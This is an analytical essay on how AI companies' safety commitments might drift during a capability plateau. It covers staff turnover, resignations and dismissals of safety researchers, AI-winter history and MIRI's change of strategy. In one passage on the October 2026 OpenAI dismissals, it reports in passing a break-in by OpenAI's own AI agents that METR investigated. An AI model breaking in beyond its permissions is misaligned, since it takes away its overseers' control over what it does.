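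During a hiring freeze, the committed share of staff has no lower limit if committed people leave faster than others. Suppose Larkfield starts with 100 staff, 60 of them committed, and stops hiring. Each year, 20% of the committed staff and 10% of the others leave. After five years, about 20 committed people and 24 others remain, a committed share of about 45%. After ten years, about 6 and 14 remain, and the share is 32%. If Larkfield had instead replaced everyone who left and filled half the vacancies with committed people, the share would also have been about 45% after five years, but 39% after ten, and it would never have fallen below a third.

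The two models give different results for a hiring freeze because they differ in who leaves and whether people can change. In the first, employees who don't fit the culture leave and managers teach everyone else, while in the second, committed employees leave and nobody can win over their colleagues. A real company would lie somewhere between them. To hold the committed share at 60% during the freeze, Larkfield would need to persuade about one in fifteen of its remaining uncommitted staff each year. That might be feasible with good teaching, but probably not if the best teachers are among those who leave.

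Selective hiring raises h. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* quotes Anthropic staff on a culture interview that every candidate takes and on the company's willingness to turn away top candidates who do not share its mission. The interview is less reliable when candidates could become rich by passing it. Fore (2026) reports that Anthropic's leaders worry about recruits who put money before the mission, and that the company now raises the subject in its interviews.

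A plateau could even reverse which employees leave faster. People who joined for the shares would have less reason to stay once the shares stopped rising, while people who joined for the mission might accept lower pay. Uncommitted staff would then leave at a higher rate than committed staff (d_u > d_c), and the company would become smaller and more committed. Alternatively, committed staff might leave because they thought the danger had receded or because managers had stopped listening to them. The formula gives opposite answers in these cases, so a forecast about founding values needs some account of why people leave.

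### Does turnover cause drift or follow it?

The best evidence on staff turnover and founding values comes from Silicon Valley in the 1990s. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) uses data from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young firms in computing, telecommunications, medical and biological technology, and semiconductors. The firms had at least 10 employees when the researchers chose them. Most were no more than ten years old, and the typical firm was six. The researchers approached 376 firms, and 173 agreed to take part. The turnover analysis covers more than 100 of them between 1991 and 1995.

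The researchers asked each firm's founder whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the model at the time of the interview. Two of the researchers independently coded the answers on three points. The first was whether a sense of belonging (which they call "love"), interesting work or money should tie employees to the firm. The second was whether the firm chose people for immediate skills, long-term potential or cultural fit. The third was whether peers, professional standards, formal procedures or the boss in person kept work under control.

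These choices allow 36 combinations, but most firms used one of five. In the "commitment" model, a firm hires for cultural fit, relies on strong emotional bonds and lets colleagues keep each other in line. A company that screens every recruit for belief in its mission resembles this type. In the "star" model, a firm hires elite people for their potential, gives them challenging work and leaves them alone, much as an academic research laboratory does.

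Firms that changed the founders' model had higher turnover, which hurt their revenue growth. The extra departures appeared to be mostly among the most senior employees. Baron and colleagues attribute this to "old guard disenchantment", in which people who joined under one understanding leave when the firm replaces it with another. In earlier work they had found that founders' models also affected how bureaucratic a firm became and how likely it was to replace its founder or go public.

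If this carries over to AI companies, a wave of safety departures may be a sign of drift that has already happened, and paying people more to stay would not reverse it. But the departures can also speed up the drift, since the people who leave are the ones who would have resisted the next change. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned over a shift in the company's culture after many important colleagues had left, and those earlier departures helped cause hers.

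The Stanford result warrants caution for several reasons. Founders described their original plans years later and may have made them sound more coherent than they were. Coders assigned ambiguous answers to default categories that together make up the most common model, "engineering", which could hide some changes. A firm's troubles may also cause it both to change its model and to lose its veterans. Finally, an employment model is not a safety commitment. A company that switched from peer control to formal procedures could become more careful as a result, even if the switch annoyed employees who had liked the informality.

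Google DeepMind is a recent parallel. Former and current staff told Nolan that the laboratory had turned from open-ended science towards improving and selling Gemini, Google's main AI model. One former engineer said that those who joined before 2023 had thought they were joining a research laboratory. DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing. The paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left. The departures may partly reflect disenchantment among longer-serving staff, but Nolan's sources also mentioned cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind changed course to catch up with competitors. A stalled company's motive would instead be the need for revenue, but it might ask its researchers to make a similar shift.

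### Retention at AI companies

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that follows the careers of more than 650 million people through its own data platform. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they give the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. As an illustration, the last two columns below convert these shares into a constant yearly exit rate and extend it to ten years.

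| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly exit rate | Would remain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 14% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 11% |

The retention gap between Anthropic and OpenAI looks modest after two years, but if it persisted, Anthropic would have more than twice as large a share of these recruits left after ten. That is a big assumption, because newcomers often leave at different rates from veterans, and retention during a boom, when rivals are bidding for staff, is a poor guide to retention during a plateau. Anthropic's figure also rests on a small group of early recruits, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that small headcounts and short histories make retention at both companies hard to assess.

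Zeki's more recent figures, from August 2026, instead compare arrivals with departures, based on public information about 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. For each person who left in 2025, Anthropic hired 22, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios measure hires per departure, not the share of staff who leave. A company with 100 staff that loses 10 and hires 120 has a ratio of 12. If it loses 10 again the next year but hires only 20, the ratio falls to 2. During a plateau, the ratio would drop sharply at every company that stopped hiring, even if its staff were content.

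People who leave one AI company often go to another. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. While several companies are hiring, selective departures from one can therefore strengthen the culture of another. If all of them stopped hiring at once, unhappy staff would have to stay, leave the field or find work at non-profits, whose donors might be short of money too. Fewer people might then leave, even if staff were no more loyal.

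These figures give a plausible range for the average exit rate, about 10% to 20% a year. They do not separate safety staff from their colleagues, or committed staff from uncommitted staff, so they do not give the difference between d_c and d_u, which the selective-exit calculation depends on.

### Why safety staff resigned

The people who resigned publicly between 2024 and 2026 usually gave reasons, and a plateau would weaken some of those reasons but not others.

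Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved his team the same month. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October after more than six years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes him as one of the last of OpenAI's early safety-focused staff. He wanted more freedom to publish, and said that OpenAI had offered to support his later work. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026, on the same day that the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, as she noted in a newspaper essay. A company whose models had stopped improving would still want products and advertising revenue, perhaps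 more urgently, so people like Leike and Hitzig would have at least as much reason to leave.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that many of his colleagues who worked on AGI safety left in 2024 because they thought, as he did, that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into the dangers of AGI (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Several years without progress would weaken the first concern, but the chilling effect could persist for as long as a company controls what its researchers may publish.

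Robinson's case combines both kinds of reason. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, and wrote that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR in an interview that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He mainly criticized the company's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He thinks this guarantees regular failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A plateau would slow the pace of launches and might stop the failures from growing, but it would not by itself stop the company from releasing systems before looking for problems.

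The most widely read resignation of 2026 fits the old-guard pattern poorly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after only four months, having previously worked at OpenAI. He was a pretraining researcher, working on the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not on the safety staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to.

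Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. His departure shows that a committed employee may leave over where a company is heading, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's commitments had already eroded. In a plateau, the race that worried him would presumably be slower.

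Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that staff there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the most worried people have not been the first to leave, which is evidence against strong selective exit at Anthropic so far. But this is one manager's impression, and people who worry about extinction may still be unwilling to hold back a product. Anthropic says it keeps building because a less careful rival would otherwise win, and that argument appeals to the people who worry most.

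### Dismissals and the silent majority

Resignations and dismissals both take a person off the safety staff, so they have the same effect in the selective-exit formula. They suggest different remedies, though, because the employee decides to resign while the employer decides to dismiss. A company that dismisses committed staff therefore can't attribute their loss to the labour market.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate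 a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents, and Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not described the violations in detail, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

The three also warned that the company's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, staff who stay quiet to keep their jobs still count as committed in the arithmetic, but they no longer teach newcomers that it is normal to object to a launch.

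All these cases come from a biased sample. A researcher who leaves for better pay or because of a new baby has little reason to publish an essay about it, and reporters have little reason to quote them. Some people with serious objections also leave quietly, because they want another job in the industry or still own shares in the company. Coxon stressed that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so gained nothing by talking up the company's value, but most people in his position do have something to lose.

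The number of public resignations is a poor guide to the exit rate. Larkfield's safety team of 60 would lose 6 people a year at a 10% exit rate and 12 at 20%, but one or two might write an open letter in either case. The company's personnel records would show the difference. Larkfield could publish the yearly exit rates of its safety staff and its other researchers, listing resignations and dismissals separately and giving each group's average length of service. If it started before a plateau, outsiders could compare later rates with a normal one.

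## What happened to AI laboratories and companies in the AI winters

Most histories describe two AI winters, periods when AI laboratories and companies lost funding. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980 and the second began in 1987. The organisations that went through them had no alignment commitments. Their purposes were scientific, such as building a machine that could reason, or commercial, such as selling software that could do an expert's job. The winters therefore show how research goals fare when money runs short, not safety goals. Safety commitments would probably have fewer defenders among funders, because sponsors in the 1970s were paying for the research goal itself, whereas a safety commitment limits what a company can sell.

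### Military money and its conditions

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) paid for most American AI research and asked for little in return. Laboratories could choose their own goals, but only as long as ARPA kept funding them on those terms. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the example of Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives.

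Machine translation lost its sponsors first. American agencies had supported it since 1954, hoping to read Russian documents quickly. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), an expert panel whose sponsors included the CIA and the Pentagon, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million by then, and further funding dried up. The panel had evidence for its view, so the cut was closer to a justified revision than to erosion. But in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh blames the field's reliance on a handful of funders, which let a single report do so much damage.

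Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred ARPA from funding research that had no direct relation to military needs. Many accounts date the amendment to 1969, while Haigh dates it to 1973. Its supporters wanted to reduce the military's power over university research, which had worried legislators during the Vietnam War. But the amendment increased the military's influence over AI laboratories that still depended on ARPA, because money that had come with few conditions now came with military ones.

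The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had been building Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements. The work required basic research on planning, language and vision, and the National Research Council judges that the results have endured. SRI still drew heavy criticism because its funder, ARPA, had begun to expect something else. When ARPA's money for the robot ran out, SRI researcher Peter Hart turned to PROSPECTOR, an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from human specialists) for geology. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and in 1983 co-founded a firm that sold expert-system services, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

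Each of Hart's moves followed the available money, but even someone with a secure income might have left Shakey for expert systems. By the 1970s many researchers had concluded from their own results that general methods of reasoning would not get programs far without a great deal of specific knowledge. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are for computers, also suggested that many of the problems they had chosen had no clever shortcut.

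DARPA had hoped that Carnegie Mellon University would build a system that obeyed a pilot's spoken commands. The university's researchers built one that understood speech only if the words came in a particular order, and DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, thought his colleagues had trapped themselves by promising DARPA too much at the start. When they delivered less, they felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. A company that has told its investors to expect a breakthrough every year could fall into the same trap during a plateau.

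It is harder to tell how much the laboratories changed their work and how much they changed only their descriptions of it. *A Look up the Road to AI* (1975), a note in the computer files of Stanford's AI laboratory, sets out to link current AI research to uses "of direct interest to the Department of Defense". A laboratory could write such a note without changing its research. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was the military's servant, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master", and Haigh thinks that the founders of AI mostly diverted Cold War money to their own obsessions. If they are right, some of the apparent drift was only in how the laboratories presented their work to funders. Such descriptions can still do harm, because new students and new programme managers may take them at face value.

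### Edinburgh after the Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill in 1972 to review AI, and published his report the next year. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but rejected the ambition to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, which then mostly meant building robots. He expected researchers to abandon that ambition within 25 years.

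According to Haigh, the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, puts more weight on quarrels inside the laboratory. The founders disagreed from the beginning about the nature and aims of AI. Michie wanted to find principles for designing intelligent robots, while Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins wanted to understand the mind. The council found out about this disagreement, which made it harder for the laboratory to defend its purpose to its sceptical sponsor.

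By 1973, Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts. The following year the university merged its AI groups into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and moved Michie to a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Howe, who led the department from 1977 to 1996, lists its main work in the decade after the merger as automated reasoning, models of human thought, children's learning and the theory of computation, but does not mention robotics. The department kept the name "artificial intelligence" and produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog.

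The department also began to teach undergraduates, which Michie's generation had not done. Teaching departments are harder to close than those that only do research, and the courses probably helped this one survive with few resources. Williams (2024) reports that it had only four academic staff by 1979. In 1983 the British government launched the Alvey programme, a £350 million response to Japanese competition in computing, and the academic staff grew from 4 to 15. Robotics returned as one of the department's four main areas of research.

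Work on the robotics goal largely stopped for about ten years and resumed when a sponsor wanted it. It could resume because a few people who knew the field still worked there. When commercial interest rose suddenly in the 1980s, the department set up a separate non-profit institute to do applied work for companies, so that the department itself could continue with research. The institute had about 20 technical staff and a yearly turnover of just under £1 million.

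### Was the first winter a general decline?

Howe remembers a "massive loss of confidence in AI" that lasted a decade in Britain and affected the United States to a lesser extent. Haigh disputes that the field as a whole declined. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

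Haigh attributes the discrepancy to cuts that mostly hit a few famous laboratories with large ARPA contracts. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad decade came to be remembered as the whole field's. Haigh offers the membership figures only as a first step. Membership is a weak measure of research, since joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. The figures also describe a mainly American organisation, so its growth is compatible with Edinburgh having a department of four.

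The two readings have different implications for mission drift. If money and interest fell everywhere, researchers had nowhere else to go, and a laboratory that changed its goals was adapting to a field-wide shortage. If Haigh is right, the laboratories that had to change were the ones that relied on a single generous sponsor, and a researcher who disliked the new conditions could look for a post at the many universities taking up AI. Drift would then depend more on how a laboratory raised its money than on the state of the field. Today's leading AI companies, like the ARPA laboratories, are few and need very expensive computers, but unlike those laboratories they have customers.

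Growth might have changed the field's goals even without cuts. At least 64% of SIGART's members in 1978 had joined since 1973, and in Harrison and Carroll's model such rapid recruitment weakens a culture. Yet the founders kept much of their influence. Six of the nine researchers who gave invited papers at the main international AI conference of 1977 were founders, former students of a founder, or, in one case, a student of a founder's former student.

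### The collapse of the Lisp and expert-system companies

Historians do not dispute the second winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, and its best-documented victims are companies. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT master's thesis, traced what became of more than a dozen of them. Phillips chose the period because so many firms had failed in it, and relied on press reports and interviews with participants about a decade later, so the thesis is more reliable on how firms failed than on how often.

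| Company | Original business | Money | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | Over $70 million in venture funding | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | Lisp machines | $40 million from investors | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| Palladian | Expert systems for business decisions | Over $20 million in venture funding | Closed in 1989 |
| Teknowledge | Tools for building expert systems | Lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988 | Merged, then returned to profit selling other software |
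| IntelliCorp | Tools for building expert systems | Last profit in 1989, almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million | Business-planning software |
| Inference | Expert systems and tools | About $30 million in venture funding | Customer-service software |
| Carnegie Group | Expert systems for industry | Lost clients worth 40% of revenue in 1992 | Consulting; sold for $35 million in 1998 |
| Lucid | Lisp for ordinary computers | $15 million in venture funding; revenue never above $5 million | Tried other programming tools, then sold off in pieces |

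American AI researchers preferred to program in Lisp, and a Lisp machine was a workstation built to run it quickly. In 1986 the market for these machines was worth $200 million, and Symbolics had 58% of it. General-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems then became good enough for most customers at about half the price. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years.

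Symbolics laid off staff, replaced its founder, moved into graphics and turned towards software. It eventually began to rewrite its Lisp products in C++, a language for ordinary programmers. In 1986 it had signed ten-year leases on offices for the larger company it expected to become, and it struggled to sublet them. It returned to profit for a while but filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Symbolics had fallen behind rival workstations that were improving quickly, so its trouble was not a capability plateau.

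Expert-system firms sold software that was supposed to replace scarce experts, but their customers found that they needed new experts to maintain it. The computer maker DEC, which owned the most famous expert system, said that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few companies could afford that many.

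Customers who couldn't use the tools would pay someone to build a system for them, so the firms turned to consulting. Inference's consulting unit earned all of the firm's profit from 1988 to 1990. At Carnegie Group, custom work brought in 90% of revenue in 1986 and still 70% about four years later. Consulting kept the firms in business, but it let a few clients decide what the firms worked on. Applied Expert Systems, which made software for financial planners, lost its main client after a change in tax law, and its yearly revenue fell from $8 or $9 million to $2 million in a day.

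Investors also changed what companies did by replacing their managers. Inference raised at least eight rounds of venture capital, and its investors replaced its managers several times. The new managers changed the company's direction, sometimes with bad results, though one such change led to a stock-market listing. A purpose that existed mainly in the founders' heads would not have survived these changes of management, whatever the ordinary staff believed.

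Not every change in the table is mission drift. Teknowledge upset other AI researchers in 1985 by announcing that it would stop using Lisp, but Lisp was only a tool for building expert systems. IntelliCorp went further when it moved into business-planning software, but even that was unremarkable for a commercial firm, whose duty was to find something people would buy. A company founded to work on AI safety that made the same move would be giving up its stated reason for existing.

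### The Strategic Computing Initiative and the changing of names

DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme that cost about $1 billion. Fear of Japan's national computing project helped DARPA win the money, and it promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. By 1985 the programme had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

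The vehicle did not meet expectations, and DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987. That year Jack Schwarz took over the office that ran the programme. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and, in the words of the historian Pamela McCorduck, cut AI "deeply and brutally". He thought DARPA should fund whatever technology looked most promising, and that AI was not it. The programme's leaders shifted its computing research towards very fast machines for numerical work. The programme officially continued until 1993, but for much of that time it was no longer trying to build the reasoning machines it had promised. A company could similarly keep the wording of its safety framework while moving the budget elsewhere.

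DARPA could reasonably argue that it had been right to insist on practical military results. The programme had helped to fund Carnegie Mellon's research on self-driving vehicles, which laid foundations for later driverless cars. DART, a tool for scheduling the movement of troops and supplies to the Gulf War, had saved enough by 1995 to offset everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years.

At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the money disappears and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". That is roughly what happened. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that companies kept selling rule-based automation in the 1990s under the name "business logic". Academic researchers preferred terms such as "machine learning" and "informatics", partly to avoid the label "AI", which discouraged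 funders.

Renaming AI work could protect its original goal or hide that the goal had been dropped. It also makes the second winter look deeper in some statistics than it was. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s, but some of the work had only changed its name. Attendance at AI conferences, which fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, is better evidence of a real decline. If a company renamed its alignment team "product quality" during a plateau, outsiders would likewise have to find out what the team still worked on and whether it could still stop a release.

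### Which groups kept their aims

Ted Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial hopes drive AI booms, but that the busts also damage research that had little to do with those hopes. Universities nevertheless changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared after 1987 or that many established professors moved to other subjects. Grants became scarcer, which mainly hurt graduate students and researchers on temporary contracts. Tenure therefore protected the people who already held a goal better than it protected their successors, but an institution needs to protect both to keep the same goal over time.

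The revival of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, shows that a goal can survive outside the main institutions. By the 1980s the leading AI textbooks left neural networks out or dismissed them in a sentence or two. Researchers kept working on them in engineering and psychology departments, and later in industrial laboratories such as Bell Labs. They needed little money compared with the big AI projects, and few relied on the approval of MIT, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. IBM's speech-recognition group also persisted from the 1970s into the 1990s. Its sponsor hoped that speech recognition would sell large computers, and did not consider the work AI.

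A company's source of funding mattered a great deal. Lucid took venture capital, and its investors needed the Lisp market to grow dramatically. When it didn't, Lucid had to find another product or close. Franz, a small private company founded at about the same time, continued to sell Lisp. Phillips suggests that Lucid could have survived the same way, with revenue of perhaps $1.5 million a year. Gold Hill, which sold Lisp for personal computers, shrank from 85 employees to about 10 under pressure from its investors. A few employees then bought the company, kept developing its Lisp products and made a profit. Ascent Technology, a firm that came out of MIT's AI laboratory and helped write DART, took no venture capital, grew slowly and had about 30 staff after a decade.

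The groups that kept their aims tended to be small and to have money from people who did not expect a large return. The Edinburgh department, the neural-network researchers and the owners of Franz and Gold Hill fit this pattern. Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense, is an exception, since it began as one of the most ambitious projects of the boom and still outlasted the second winter. Survivors are also easier to find than failures, because small groups that gave up their goals in 1990 left few records. Historians would have paid less attention to the neural-network researchers if those researchers had been wrong.

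Small size would also be a poor remedy for an AI company. Franz could stay with Lisp because nobody needed the company to be large. An AI company that shrank to 30 people to keep its alignment commitment would honestly keep it, but the commitment would cover very little of the AI in use. For a company that remains large, Edinburgh's four academics may be a more useful precedent. They were a small group with secure salaries and their own reason to exist, and they preserved the expertise the department needed to rebuild robotics when funding returned.

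Researchers are sometimes right to give up a goal. Many of the goals that weakened in the second winter depended on hand-written rules, which later gave way to systems that learn from data. Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made the field more varied and more interesting. But for a while the field also neglected its original ambition. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, observed that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". An organisation with an alignment commitment should be willing to drop a safety method that has failed, while keeping the promise that the method was supposed to fulfil.

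### Ethical objections in the period

The closest thing to a safety commitment in these years was opposition to military uses of computing, and it came mainly from individuals. At MIT, antiwar protesters forced the AI laboratory to work behind locked doors and barricades, but the laboratory continued to take Pentagon money. Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, claimed that the Defense Department interfered less with research than a civilian department would have. In the early 1980s a group of computer scientists founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which warned against relying on computers to control nuclear weapons. Its members joined as private citizens, and their membership did not commit their employers to anything.

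Geoffrey Hinton, a leader of the neural-network revival, was a young professor at Carnegie Mellon during the boom. He left for the University of Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile-defence programme. This is one documented case of selective exit on ethical grounds, and doesn't show how common such departures were. His move still had large consequences, because he and his collaborators later made Canada the centre of research on deep learning.

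## AI projects that went on for years without the progress they sought

The laboratories of the AI winters had no alignment commitments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked on alignment since about 2003, and its largest research effort failed. Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense, has pursued a purely technical goal since 1984. Both projects stalled while the rest of AI advanced, so neither went through a capability plateau. Their histories still show how people respond when years of their own work produce little, a situation the staff of a stalled AI company would also face.

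### MIRI's first turn and its quiet decade

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. They wanted to build AI smarter than people as quickly as possible. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be a more moral one. After looking into the question, Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what he called "the Friendly AI problem", now known as alignment.

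Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since 2023, describes the goal as the same throughout, namely that the long-term future should go well. At that level of generality nothing changed in 2003, but hardly anything could ever count as a change. Someone who had donated in 2000 to hasten AI would have noticed a difference. The cause of the turn is more informative than the mission statement. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the danger, and the organisation had no product or investor that stood to gain, so this looks like a justified revision. (The account is MIRI's own, written two decades later.)

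The next ten years most resemble a plateau in MIRI's history. Few scientists took the danger seriously, and most people thought AI was a long way from matching human beings. MIRI did not change its subject, but it spent much of its effort finding people who might care about it. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities concerned with existential risk and with better reasoning. It also organised a conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold the conference, along with its own name and web domain, and the next month it took the name MIRI.

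MIRI held to an unfashionable purpose for a decade, partly because an organisation small enough to live in four apartments doesn't need much outside enthusiasm to keep going. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how a company that has to pay for data centres and thousands of staff would behave.

### The research that "largely failed"

In 2013 MIRI made mathematics its main work. Its programme, agent foundations, is an attempt to work out what it means for a system to reason, make decisions and pursue goals, ideally before anyone builds a dangerous one. Two examples date from 2020. The usual models of an agent assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, but Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat that boundary as only one way to divide up a situation. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside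 every hypothesis being considered.

MIRI began a second programme in 2017, which soon became its main one. It said at the time that the new work relied much more on hands-on programming. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer makes a vast number of small numerical adjustments that reduce the system's errors. The resulting systems work, but nobody can easily tell how. MIRI hoped to find other foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and therefore to align. It nearly met its plan to hire about ten researchers in two years, which would bring its research team to 20 by early 2020. In December 2019 it reported steady progress on the new work but disappointing concrete results.

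A year later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old work and others began new experiments.

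Few organisations describe their main project this way, and MIRI's finances made it easier. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Donors had given about $6.4 million that year, more than two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. That spring Open Philanthropy had also promised $7.7 million over two years as general support, which MIRI could spend as it saw fit. MIRI skipped its winter fundraiser because it preferred to ask for money when it had a plan to show. Shareholders would probably not give a company two years to rethink its work after a similar announcement.

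However, MIRI kept most of this research secret by default, and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. An outsider in 2019 could not have known that the programme was failing, and still can't examine why it did. Recognising the failure depended on a few senior people being willing to judge their own work harshly. They did so after about three years, but an organisation less willing to admit failure could have used the same secrecy to continue for ten.

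Soares gave another reason for stopping. He thought that if alignment research was going too slowly to finish before someone built AGI, it was better to drop it and try something else. Suppose a line of research needs another 15 years. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away, so the research would finish too late. If a plateau moved their estimate to 25 years, the same research at the same speed would be worth continuing. By this reasoning, a plateau should make safety researchers more patient with slow, basic work, though their donors might not be.

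### From aligning AI to stopping it

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and mostly failed to find one. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2023, some at MIRI came to think there was even less time for technical research, because GPT-4 and its predecessor were more capable than they had expected. Politicians and the public also took the idea of extinction more seriously that year than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

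MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this a major shift and said the new aim was an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI (2024) then stated the objective of its communications as "Shut it down". MIRI continued some research, including the work of a new technical governance team on problems such an agreement would raise.

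This was a much bigger change of method than the one in 2017. MIRI lost faith in making AI systems act as intended and shifted its effort to the other half of an alignment commitment, which is holding those systems back. Donors who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe could still see the same purpose in its work, but those who wanted theorems might not.

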